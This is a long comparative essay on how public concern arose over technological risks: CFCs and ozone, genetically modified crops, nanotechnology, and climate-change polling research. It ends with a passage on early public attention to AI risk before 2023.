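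Consumers began avoiding CFCs before the government banned them. World use had been growing by about 10 per cent a year, but it fell by about 15 per cent between 1974 and 1975. The whole fall was in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have dropped by roughly 30 per cent in a year. *Resources* attributed the fall to bad publicity. There was also a recession, but it hit Europe and Japan too, where use did not fall. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), CFC releases from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41 per cent before any federal ban applied.

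People could easily give up CFC sprays because they had other ways to apply deodorant. Manufacturers could switch to pumps or to hydrocarbon propellants, which were more flammable but cheaper, and some had started switching before 1974. SC Johnson says that it dropped CFCs from its aerosols worldwide in 1975, while an executive elsewhere in the industry urged it to wait for a longer study. The company's account is self-promotional, but its decision did show other firms that they could manage without CFCs.

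In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that continuing to release CFCs at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone, with a range of 2 to 20 per cent. It said that regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but that waiting two more years would change the loss by no more than a sixth of a percentage point. Federal agencies began announcing restrictions within a month anyway. In November the Consumer Product Safety Commission granted the NRDC's petition, and in March 1978 it and two other agencies ordered an end to nearly all CFC aerosols. According to the commission, officials estimated that the industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, though consumers would probably save money.

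The government acted faster than its scientific advisers thought necessary. A likely reason is that falling sales had left the aerosol industry with much less business to defend.

### The slack years and the ozone hole

The ban affected public concern much as the 1963 test ban treaty had. It took CFCs out of household sprays, and most people stopped thinking about the rest of the problem. CFCs were still going into refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents, which had no equally cheap substitutes. When the EPA proposed to limit total production in 1980, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it, and the Reagan administration dropped the proposal. DuPont, the largest producer, wound down its search for substitutes. The science also became less alarming for a while, and by 1984 the Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss was only 2 to 4 per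 cent. World production of the main CFCs began to rise again, and by 1987 it was close to its 1974 peak.

The NRDC kept campaigning without much public interest, and in 1984 it sued the EPA for failing to regulate. Diplomats also kept talking, and EBSCO says the American ban had made other countries more willing to discuss the problem. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which promised cooperation on research but set no limits on CFCs.

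Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay now fell each spring to about 40 per cent below its former level. Nobody had predicted this. Satellite pictures soon showed a hole over the whole continent, which gave the public its first visible sign of ozone loss.

Industry changed its position in September 1986, when the Alliance and DuPont said they would accept international limits. They had good commercial reasons, since the NRDC's lawsuit made new American rules likely and a treaty would bind their European competitors too. DuPont also believed it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A year later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main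 CFCs by the end of the century.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the ozone hole brought about the treaty. He said the negotiators relied on the general theory because the cause of the hole was still in dispute. Aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine came out only after the signing. Even so, it must have been harder for a minister to oppose a treaty while newspapers were printing pictures of the hole. The hole's effect on later decisions is clearer. In March 1988 scientists reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. National Geographic's *Healing the Ozone Layer* (2013) quotes Molina as saying that society was solving the problem.

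Publicity, a legal petition and cheap substitutes were enough to bring about the American ban on CFC spray cans, before anyone had discovered the ozone hole and without the main producers' consent. They could not have produced the Montreal Protocol, because consumers couldn't boycott CFCs used in manufacturing, such as the solvent that cleaned the circuit boards in their radios. The producers' change of position was probably the most important step toward the protocol, and the NRDC's lawsuit helped bring about that change.

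### The same science in Europe

European governments had read the same papers. Sweden banned most CFC aerosols from 1979, and the Netherlands required labels on them. But the European Community agreed only to cut aerosol use by 30 per cent from its 1976 level by the end of 1981, and to stop adding production capacity. In the talks before Montreal, the United States and its allies first proposed extending their aerosol bans worldwide, while the Community proposed extending its cap on production capacity.

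British shoppers eventually reacted like Americans. In early 1988, while Friends of the Earth was organising a boycott, the largest British makers of toiletry sprays promised to give up CFCs by the end of 1989. That was more than thirteen years after the theory appeared, so publishing the science was not enough to create concern.

The gap has several possible explanations. The scientists who spoke out lived in the United States, where Congress held hearings and groups like the NRDC could force agencies to respond. Britain and France had large CFC producers with close ties to government. They were also building Concorde, which American critics had accused of threatening the ozone layer, so their officials had some reason to distrust an American ozone scare. The comparison can't show which of these mattered most, but it is evidence against the idea that a sound warning spreads by itself.

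### What the two cases share

Few people had to agree in either case. In 1978 the EPA listed five American companies that produced CFCs in bulk. Most of the leading molecular biologists could fit into one conference centre, and many of them depended on NIH grants. Berg later wrote on the Nobel Prize website that he doubted the Asilomar model would work for more recent conflicts.

The early requests were also specific. Berg's committee named two kinds of experiment, and the NRDC named spray cans. A biologist or a shopper could comply the same day, without waiting for a new law or giving up much. The experts made these requests publicly and under their own names, while some colleagues thought they were exaggerating.

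Leaded petrol in 1925 shared most of these features, but the industry then paid for nearly all the research. In the 1970s, scientists who did not work for the producers checked both warnings within a few years. They mostly confirmed the one about CFCs and found little to support the one about recombinant DNA.

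## Genetically modified crops and nanotechnology: similar warnings, different publics

Recombinant DNA reached supermarkets about two decades after Asilomar, mostly in genetically modified (GM) crops. Scientists had given these plants new genes, usually to help them survive a weedkiller or resist insects. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that farmers around the world planted 4 million acres of GM crops in 1996 and more than 100 million in 2000. By then over half of the American soybean crop came from GM seed. The United States also exported soybeans and maize to Europe, where GM material began to arrive in the autumn of 1996.

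Americans mostly accepted genetically modified crops, while Europeans mostly rejected them. The crops were the same, so their actual risks can't explain the difference. That makes the comparison fairly close to a natural experiment, but regulators, shops, farmers and recent food scares also differed, so the comparison can rule out explanations more easily than it can prove one.

### What shoppers could see

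The first GM foods carried labels, and people bought them. In May 1994 an American company, Calgene, began selling the Flavr Savr tomato, promising summer taste all year round (*The Growth Of Genetically Modified Foods*, Invention & Technology). Two British supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995–96. Nettleton (1999), a supporter of the technology, recalled that the labelled paste sold briskly at Sainsbury's.

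GM soya was harder to notice or avoid. Exporters mixed it with ordinary soya, which goes into many processed foods, so European manufacturers could not tell customers which products contained it. It also benefited farmers but offered shoppers nothing. US regulators had decided in 1992 that GM foods needed no special label, so most Americans ate them without any reason to think about it.

### How far opinion moved

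The best-known comparison appeared in *Science* in 1999. George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues compared a 1996 survey of 17 European countries with a 1997 American survey. The Irish Times' *Americans are 'more positive' about GM foods than Europeans* reported that Europeans felt threatened by genetic engineering and distrusted its regulators well before the main controversy. Americans knew less of the textbook science but supported GM food much more. Other surveys also found a gap between the two publics.

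European opinion then hardened. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, Gaskell (2000) compared the 1996 survey with one from 1999 that questioned 16,082 people. Both surveys asked whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage it. Gaskell grouped people by their pattern of answers. Supporters saw no risk, "risk-tolerant" supporters saw some but accepted it, and opponents gave the unfavourable answer to all four questions. His headline figures covered only the "decided public", the people who fitted one of these patterns.

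| View of GM food | Decided public, 1996 | Decided public, 1999 | Everyone, 1996 | Everyone, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 31% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Risk-tolerant supporters | 30% | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| Opponents | 39% | 53% | 20% | 24% |
| No clear pattern | – | – | 48% | 55% |

Opponents of GM food became a majority of respondents who had an opinion, but their share of all respondents rose by only four percentage points. Support fell more, from 32 to 21 per cent, and many former supporters seem to have become unsure rather than hostile.

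*Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003) cites a 2001 survey in which 70.9 per cent of Europeans agreed that they did not want GM food, 56.4 per cent thought it dangerous, and 95 per cent wanted the right to choose. The survey found much more opposition than Gaskell's, but its questions were simpler and too different to establish a trend. In the United States, a food-industry body found that willingness to buy GM food declined only a little between 1997 and 2002. Its questions mentioned the benefits of GM food, so the trend is more informative than the level of willingness.

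The laws diverged too. The European Union (EU) introduced labelling rules in September 1998 and stopped approving new GM products from 1999. Approvals resumed in 2004, under stricter rules for labelling and tracing ingredients. The United States kept its lighter system and in 2003 filed a complaint against the EU at the World Trade Organization. *Seeds, food and trade wars* calls the link between this dispute and public opinion "tenuous" and points to interest groups on both sides, although *Science*'s surveys might suggest that two angry publics had forced their governments into it.

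### Ten days in February

The shift in British public opinion is the best documented. In *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a report written for Parliament, Durant and Lindsey (2000) describe a public that was cautiously favourable in 1996 and sceptical by late 1999. In August 1998 the food scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. He had not published the work, and his institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 the *Guardian* printed a letter from 22 scientists supporting him, and GM food led the national news for eight to ten days.

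The letter set off the largest burst of coverage, but the *Daily Mail* and the *Independent on Sunday* had launched campaigns against GM food the weekend before, and the leader of the Opposition was asking for a moratorium. At the height of the controversy, Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the Prime Minister's house. Political journalists wrote roughly a third of the news stories, and science and technology reporters roughly a tenth. Durant and Lindsey found that sensational headlines came from campaigning newspapers, whether tabloid or broadsheet. The *Express* ran the headline "Mutant crops could kill you", and the *Guardian* warned that the crops might drive birds to extinction.

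The government kept defending the technology, but it reorganised regulation and tightened it in many areas. Most of the food industry stopped using GM ingredients.

### Why Europe and not America

Many Europeans blamed BSE, or mad cow disease, for the distrust. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Before February 1999, as many as a quarter of British newspaper articles on GM food also mentioned BSE. Durant and Lindsey took this as strong confirmation that BSE helped trigger the debate. It shows that journalists connected the two, but it is weaker evidence that their readers did.

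National differences within Europe fit this explanation badly. Britain had most of the BSE cases, but in 1999 opponents made up 53 per cent of its decided public, the same as the European average. They made up 70 per cent in Austria and 81 per cent in Greece, neither of which had found a case by then, and Austria had been the least supportive country in 1996. BSE may help explain why Europeans reacted more strongly than Americans, but it can't explain the differences between European countries. Bonny adds that in France, scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood had also taught people that officials might hide a danger to protect an industry.

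A more general lack of trust is another possible explanation. A poll in early February 1999 found that most Britons did not trust ministers to make decisions about food safety for them. But Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues (2005), in *Imagining nanotechnology*, found no difference in 2002–03 between Americans' and Europeans' confidence in the governments, companies and scientists behind biotechnology. They write in their summary that Europeans had less confidence in regulation, which is not entirely consistent with that finding. Trust in particular food regulators may have mattered more than trust in general.

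Europeans were not simply more cautious than Americans by temperament, since they supported GM medicines and had acted more slowly against CFCs. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* attributes the split over GM crops to recent changes in how European politics dealt with risk, which at least fits Europe's shift from acting more slowly than the United States to being more cautious.

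Campaigners helped to spread concern. Greek support for biotechnology fell after an intensive national campaign that led to supermarket boycotts, though Gaskell only suggests that the campaign caused the fall. In France, a coalition of environmentalists, small farmers and critics of globalisation circulated warnings, petitions and pre-written letters to politicians. Concern also strengthened the campaigners. Bonny reports that Greenpeace's French branch was in serious financial trouble until its GM campaign revived it, so the branch's later size is partly a result of public concern.

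But American campaigners worked on the same issue with less success. In 1999 a laboratory study suggested that pollen from GM maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars, and press coverage increased. In 2000 environmental groups had taco shells tested and found traces of StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animals. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products. Organised groups were ready to use these opportunities, yet most Americans kept buying GM food. A campaign and an alarming story were therefore not enough to create widespread public concern.

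Retailers probably had a large effect on public concern. In April 1998 Iceland, a small British supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, removed GM ingredients from its own-label food. Larger rivals followed, mainly to avoid losing customers rather than because they thought the food was unsafe. Some people in Gaskell's focus groups took the withdrawal as proof that they had been eating unsafe food for years without being told. The retailers' response to public concern therefore increased it. European shoppers could also reject GM food without losing anything they valued, much as Americans had given up CFC sprays.

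Farm politics affected the laws more than it affected public opinion. By the late 1990s American farmers had planted millions of acres of genetically modified crops and sold much of their harvest abroad, so they had a strong reason to defend the crops. Few European farmers grew them, so a European government that blocked an approval upset mostly foreign farmers. In France, a farmers' union joined the opposition.

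The evidence suggests that Europeans were uneasy about genetically modified food before the big campaigns, but that campaigners and newspapers turned this unease into pressure on shops and ministers. They succeeded because the food was unlabelled and offered shoppers no benefit, and because BSE had recently discredited the officials who called the food safe.

### Concern beyond the evidence

The scientific consensus is that eating the GM crops on sale is no riskier than eating conventional ones. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) wrote in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* that the assessments pointed to "no unique risks". In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that GM and conventional crops differed in their risk to human health, but it did find that weeds resistant to weedkillers had become a serious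 problem for farmers.

The most alarming experiments did not hold up. The Royal Society found serious flaws in Pusztai's work in 1999. A 2012 French study claimed that GM maize caused serious disease in rats, but Scientific American's *Study Linking Genetically Modified Corn to Rat Tumors Is Retracted* reports that the journal withdrew it because of the small number of animals and the type used, though it found no fraud. Some researchers still dissent. In *Agricultural GMOs and their associated pesticides*, Antoniou, Robinson and colleagues (2023) object to descriptions of the crops' critics as spreading misinformation.

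More than half of Europeans therefore believed in a danger that the evidence did not support, and campaigning had helped to persuade them. This is a drawback of advocacy, because a method that draws attention to a true danger can do the same for a doubtful one. But some people opposed GM food for reasons other than safety. Even among Europeans who supported GM food and saw no risk in it, 50 per cent agreed that it threatened the natural order. People can also object to a few large companies controlling seeds without believing that GM food will make them ill.

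### The backlash that nanotechnology's developers expected

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. After seeing what had happened to GM crops, its developers feared the same would happen to their field. They had good reason to, because governments were spending heavily on nanotechnology, its enthusiasts promised to transform medicine and electronics, and its critics had a frightening story to tell.

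In April 2000, *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and had no obvious reason to attack technology. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two respects: their products might copy themselves, and small groups might be able to make them. One of his fears was "grey goo", microscopic machines that multiply until they consume the living world. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

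A more ordinary worry was that particles small enough to enter cells might be poisonous. Campaigners asked heads of state at a 2002 summit in Johannesburg to support a moratorium on new nanomaterials. In 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had also fought GM seeds, made the case in a long report. Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues found that this report, a speech by Prince Charles and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* accounted for most of the increase in coverage of the risks between 2002 and 2003. Crichton had already frightened people about genetic engineering with *Jurassic Park*.

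Advocates had little press coverage of nanotechnology to influence. From 1990 to 2003, the *New York Times* published 110 articles on it and London's *Independent* published 66. When the researchers asked whether nanotechnology would improve life over the next twenty years, 53 per cent of Europeans and 35 per cent of Americans didn't know. Only 6 per cent of Europeans and 4 per cent of Americans thought it would make things worse. Half of Americans expected an improvement, though few can have known much about nanotechnology, so their answers mostly reflected how they felt about technology in general. Among Americans who were optimistic about two of eight other technologies, 60 per cent were optimistic about nanotechnology. Europeans reached that level only if they were optimistic about seven.

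Each year from 2006 to 2009, the pollster Peter Hart surveyed about a thousand American adults on how much they had heard about nanotechnology. He conducted the surveys for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which wanted more public involvement and stronger oversight.

- In August 2006, 42 per cent had heard nothing and 10 per cent had heard a lot, according to the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*.
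- In 2007 the share who had heard a lot was 6 per cent.
- In 2008 almost half had heard nothing, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotech and Synbio* (2008) reported.
- In 2009 the figure for those who had heard nothing was apparently 37 per cent, but Technology Law Source's *Survey Says* (2009) mixes up its categories, so the improvement is uncertain.

By one estimate, the world market for goods made with nanotechnology had already reached $50 billion in 2006.

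### Why neither use nor warnings brought concern

People used nanotechnology without noticing it in sunscreens, stain-resistant trousers and car parts, where it was usually a minor improvement to a familiar product. At first people hadn't noticed GM soya either, but it was food, and European campaigners could tell shoppers which products to avoid. There was no equally obvious way to boycott nanotechnology.

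The most dramatic warnings also had little to do with anything on sale. Joy's essay warned of technology that could copy itself, which products such as sunscreen could not do. The ETC Group's concern about toxic particles was closer to real products, but nobody could identify anyone the particles had harmed. In the spring of 2006, about a hundred Germans had breathing trouble after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and for a few days nanoparticles seemed to be the cause. Tests then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles.

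Regulators acted anyway, slowly and with little public pressure. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that British and European regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals. In 2009 the EU adopted a rule requiring cosmetics makers to list nanomaterials on their labels from 2013. This was a modest success for elite advocacy and the default response, though the danger was uncertain and the rule cost little.

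### What balanced information did

Surveys kept finding that the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it more than other people did. Some commentators concluded that support would grow as more people learned about it, an idea known as the "familiarity hypothesis". The Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested this in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009.

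The researchers gave some of their 1,862 American participants no information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits, and gave the others a balanced account of both. They also measured participants' values on two scales, hierarchical to egalitarian and individualist to communitarian. They then compared how the groups weighed the risks against the benefits.

The balanced account moved people with different values in opposite directions, and did not make people more favourable overall or bring them closer together. Compared with similar people who had read nothing, hierarchical individualists, who tend to favour commerce, were more likely to think the benefits were greater than the risks. Egalitarian communitarians, who tend to blame industry for inequality and environmental damage, were more likely to think the risks were greater.

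Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, also offered an explanation for the earlier polls. People with individualist values were more likely both to read about nanotechnology and to like it, so knowing about it may not have made anyone favourable towards it.

The experiment is a warning to both information campaigners and developers, because accurate facts may divide the public rather than alarm or reassure it. But the participants read one short text about something most of them hardly knew, and the study did not follow what happened when they talked to friends or watched the news. Outside the experiment, too few people learned about nanotechnology for the public to split over it.

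European opposition to GM food was much broader than this result might suggest. In the 2001 survey, 63 per cent of students, one of the least hostile groups, rejected it, compared with 75 per cent of people aged 65 and over. These figures compare people by age and occupation rather than by values, which did predict opinions about biotechnology in Europe. Still, people with very different politics buy food, and most wanted to know what was in it.

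## Climate change: measuring what moves public concern

Researchers found very little public concern about nanotechnology to study, but for climate change they have decades of polls, which they can compare with records of the weather, the news and what politicians said. They have tried to separate the effect of the danger itself on public concern from the effect of people talking about it.

Experts understood the basic danger long before most people outside science and government took much notice. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by several degrees. Scientific advisers warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and in 1979 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that a doubling would cause about 3°C of warming.

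On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, on a day when Washington reached 98°F (37°C), the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent confident that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. Newspapers put his testimony on their front pages. He had given senators a similar warning the previous November and got little attention, so Senator Timothy Wirth arranged the next hearing for the summer. The share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from about two fifths in 1986 to about three quarters in 1990.

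Nobody can say how much of this was due to the heat, the scientist or the senator's timing. The testimony had failed to attract attention in November, without the heat. A heatwave in 1980 had killed more than a thousand Americans, but it didn't get the public talking about carbon dioxide.

### An index built from 74 surveys

*Shifting public opinion on climate change*, by the sociologists Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), is the most ambitious attempt to separate the causes. They measured how concern rose and fell in the United States between January 2002 and December 2010. No pollster had asked the same question often enough to track this, so they combined 74 surveys, which used 14 questions from six polling organisations and had 84,086 respondents.

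They used a method devised by the political scientist James Stimson, which compares answers only with earlier or later answers to the same question. Suppose the share of people who call climate change a "major threat" rises from 40 per cent in spring to 44 per cent in autumn, while in another pollster's surveys the share who call it "serious" rises from 60 to 66 per cent. Both shares have risen by a tenth. Stimson's method combines many such changes into one series, giving more weight to questions whose answers tend to move with the rest. The method produced a score for each quarter that roughly matches the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat.

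The score stayed between about 41 and 45 from 2002 to 2005, according to Ohio State University's *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are by climate change* (2012). It climbed from early 2006 to a peak of about 53 in the third quarter of 2007, then fell below 45 by the end of 2008. It rose briefly in the second quarter of 2009, around the time the House of Representatives voted on a climate bill.

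The researchers then used regressions, which estimate how the score varied with each possible cause while holding the others constant.

| Possible cause | How they measured it | Estimated effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | National indices of heat, drought, heavy rain and overall extremes | None |
| Scientific information | Articles in *Science*, stories in 15 popular science magazines, major scientific assessments | None from journal articles; slight from the other two |
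| Media coverage | Stories on three television networks, in the *New York Times* and in three news magazines | Significant, but coverage mostly followed politicians and the economy |
| Advocacy | Stories in 12 environmental and 6 conservative magazines, mentions of the film *An Inconvenient Truth* | Mostly small; strong but brief for the film |
| Politicians' cues | Statements by members of Congress, votes on climate bills, hearings | Largest |
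| Economy and war | Unemployment, economic output, oil price, American war deaths | Second largest for the economy; war also lowered concern |

Together these causes accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in the score. The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change* reports that the two strongest effects came from Congress. Concern rose when Democrats issued more statements in favour of action, and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills more often.

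Information campaigns did poorly at raising concern, with the exception of *An Inconvenient Truth*, the film presenting former vice-president Al Gore's case for action. Brulle and Jenkins say in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* that it strongly boosted concern for about a year after its release in May 2006. In an interview reproduced in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), Brulle credited the press coverage of the film, not the number of people who went to see it. Fiske had reached much the same conclusion about *The Day After*.

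But the film cannot have started the rise in concern, which began in the first quarter of 2006. Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans the previous August. The researchers tried a measure of hurricanes but left it out because hurricanes seemed to lower concern and the measure overlapped with their other weather measures. Gore's film used Katrina, so the disaster may have affected opinion partly because an advocate told people what it meant. In a regression, that influence would appear as an effect of advocacy.

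### How far to trust the estimates

The researchers had collected about twenty measures of possible causes, but nine years gave them only 36 quarters of data. With so many measures and so few quarters, a model can fit the past closely by luck. Many of these possible causes also changed together. In 2006 and early 2007 the economy was growing, the parties were cooperating on climate bills and Gore's film was in the news, but all three had stopped by the end of 2008.

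The results also depend on whether the model includes the previous quarter's concern score, which tends to resemble the current one. When Brulle and colleagues added it, every other cause lost statistical significance. They left it out of their published results, citing statisticians who had shown that including it can hide real effects. That choice is defensible, but the 80 per cent figure makes the findings look more secure than they are.

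Politicians may also be following the public. A Democrat has more reason to issue a press release about warming when voters are already worried about it, so worry that led to a press release could appear in the regression as an effect of it.

In 2017 two of the three researchers published an analysis that extended the data to the end of 2013. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates chains of causes, such as a speech leading to news coverage that raises concern. Politicians, campaign groups and the economy again influenced concern. This time the weather also had some influence, and scientific information had none. The researchers cautioned that 52 quarterly observations were too few for firm conclusions about causes, and that their fullest model probably fitted the data too closely.

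A third study from the same group covered 2001 to 2014 and tracked Democrats and Republicans separately. Extreme weather did not raise concern in either party, and scientific information raised it among Democrats only. So the group's results on weather and science changed with the method and the years. All of these results are from the United States, where the parties disagree about climate change more than in most other rich countries.

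Other researchers blame the fall in concern after 2007 more on the economy. Scruggs and Benegal, in *Declining public concern about climate change*, argue that the recession explains it best, because party politics, biased coverage and the weather don't account for how suddenly opinion changed. They found a similar pattern in Europe. This fits the idea that public problems compete for attention. But *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, from NCEL, reports that a Yale survey of 1,043 people found no connection between a decline in people's local economy and their beliefs about climate. Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions*, found that economic risk did make people in both parties more likely to deny climate change. A national recession can also worry people in towns that lose few jobs, so the Yale result doesn't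 rule out an effect of the economy as a whole.

### Heat, floods and fires close to home

A national index can easily miss a local change in concern. If a heatwave alarms Texans while the rest of the country has a mild summer, the national score will barely move. Brulle and colleagues accepted that people who live through disruptive weather might change their minds about climate change.

Studies that match people to their local weather often find that they are more convinced of climate change, or more concerned about it, after warm or extreme weather, but usually not by much or for long. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin (2012) found that for every three degrees Fahrenheit the past week was above normal, Americans were about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming, though the effect soon wore off. David Konisky and colleagues (2016) found a modest rise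 in concern, but only after recent extreme weather.

Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) found a larger effect from wildfires in California, where they compared votes on costly environmental measures. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, and hardly at all beyond 15 kilometres. The increase was concentrated in Democratic areas and was close to zero in strongly Republican ones. Many other studies find no effect of weather, and a review quoted in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* concluded that the relationship "still remains unclear".

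The broadest test so far is by Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*. They surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and estimated what share of each country's population had been exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather over the past few decades. They also asked people whether climate change had made such weather worse in their country, and how much they supported five climate policies. Support varied widely by policy. About 82 per cent very much supported protecting forests and land, but only 29 per cent very much supported higher taxes on fossil fuels.

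For five of the seven kinds of weather, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive of climate policy. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy rain, but neither link remained once the researchers accounted for the size of the country and how many of its people believed in climate change. But people who blamed climate change for the weather were consistently more supportive.

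This does not prove that blaming climate change for extreme weather makes people support climate policy. Cologna and colleagues note that people who already want such policies may be more likely to blame a storm on climate change. They also had data on each country's exposure, but not on whether a particular respondent had been flooded, and they measured support for policies, not concern. Among people who mostly did not blame climate change, support was higher in countries with more droughts, floods and wildfires, so experience may have some influence even without an explanation linking it to climate change.

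Still, the result makes sense, because people who see a flood have to hear from somebody else that warming made it more likely, and then believe it. Even a very visible disaster may therefore do little to raise concern about climate change unless scientists, reporters or campaigners have linked it to warming.

### How the American parties split

In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats but only about two fifths of Republicans thought so. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party identification mattered more and more.

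People who wanted action probably contributed to this split. In the autumn of 1997, ahead of a conference in Kyoto, the Clinton administration promoted a climate treaty and industry groups advertised against it. Jon Krosnick and his colleagues surveyed Americans before and after this debate and found that opinion hardly moved overall, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later studied decades of news coverage and found that it contained more messages about climate from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones. Republican scepticism tended to rise after these Democratic messages increased, which suggests that many Republicans were reacting against the other party and not just following their own.

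Opponents of action also organised. Companies and trade associations founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight limits on emissions. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to get average citizens to recognise "uncertainties in climate science". Brulle and Jenkins describe a "drum-beat" of Republican attacks from 2007, after Gore's film, and think it reduced concern. The gap between the parties was already wide by then, so these attacks may have widened it but did not create it. The study that tracked the parties separately found that partisan media strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them, and that Republicans became less concerned when liberal media argued against their views.

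Both sides' messages therefore seem to have pushed the parties apart, and the evidence can't establish whose messages did more. But campaigning does not always divide parties. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began a British campaign for a law to cut emissions every year. The Conservative leader, David Cameron, backed it while his party was in opposition, and the Labour government then introduced its own bill. The House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. Unlike British Conservatives, Republicans had a reason to distrust the message, because the best-known American campaigner was a former Democratic candidate for president.

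### The school strikes

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a Swedish fifteen-year-old, began skipping school to protest outside parliament. By September 2019 organisers were claiming several million participants in a single week of protests around the world. Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, asked people to choose the world's most serious problem from a list. The share who chose climate change rose from 12 per cent in 2017 to 23 per cent in April 2019.

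Those dates fit the strikes, but much of Europe also had an exceptionally hot, dry summer in 2018, and the UN climate panel published an alarming report that October. *The Power of Youth* (Marc Fabel and colleagues, 2022) partly avoided this problem by comparing places within Germany. The study used mobile phone data and a list of nearly 4,000 protests to estimate how many people from each area took part. The Green Party gained more votes where the movement was stronger, although most of the strikers were too young to vote.

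Areas with many strikers probably already differed from others, so the researchers used several methods to allow for this. They also found signs of how the strikes might have worked: children seem to have influenced their parents, local newspapers wrote more about the environment, and Green politicians posted more about climate. This is some of the best evidence that a popular movement can change how people vote, though it comes from a country that already had a large Green party to vote for.

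The American evidence is weaker. Anandita Sabherwal and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,303 adults and found that those more familiar with Thunberg were more willing to act on climate, particularly if they were liberals. But people who care about the climate are also more likely to have heard of her. In 2024, RFF's *Despite New Policies and Rising Temperatures* reported that American opinion had stayed largely the same. Among people who did not believe in climate change, the share who were highly certain fell from 43 per cent in 2020 to 37 per cent.

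The European Commission proposed its Green Deal in December 2019, and in 2021 the European Union made its target of net zero emissions by 2050 legally binding. In the United States, the House passed a climate bill in 2009 but the Senate never voted on it. Congress passed its first large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022, 34 years after Hansen's testimony. No Republican voted for it, and in 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of it.

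## Artificial intelligence to 2023: ChatGPT, the open letters and the first wave of attention

The American government responded to AI much faster than it had to climate change. It issued a long presidential order on the technology only eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. Barnett attributed the 2023 response to impressive language models and not to any special push from campaigners. But people who feared advanced AI had been writing and organising for two decades by then, and they had produced some of the signs of concern he listed.

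### A field that kept mostly to experts

Before 2022 these people worked in a few small organisations, such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They reached the public mainly through books and famous people who agreed with them. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, who ran the Oxford institute, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much cleverer than people might wipe out humanity in pursuing its goals. It became a bestseller. Elon Musk recommended it, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that December that AI could end the human race. In January 2015 a new charity, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, many of them AI researchers. The letter did not mention extinction or call for a halt to AI development.

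Few Americans followed any of this. Monmouth University polled them about AI in April 2015 and repeated the questions eight years later (Monmouth University, 2023). In 2015 only 12 per cent said they had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 30 per cent had never heard the term. Yet after the pollsters explained what AI was, 44 per cent said they were at least somewhat worried that it could threaten the existence of the human race.

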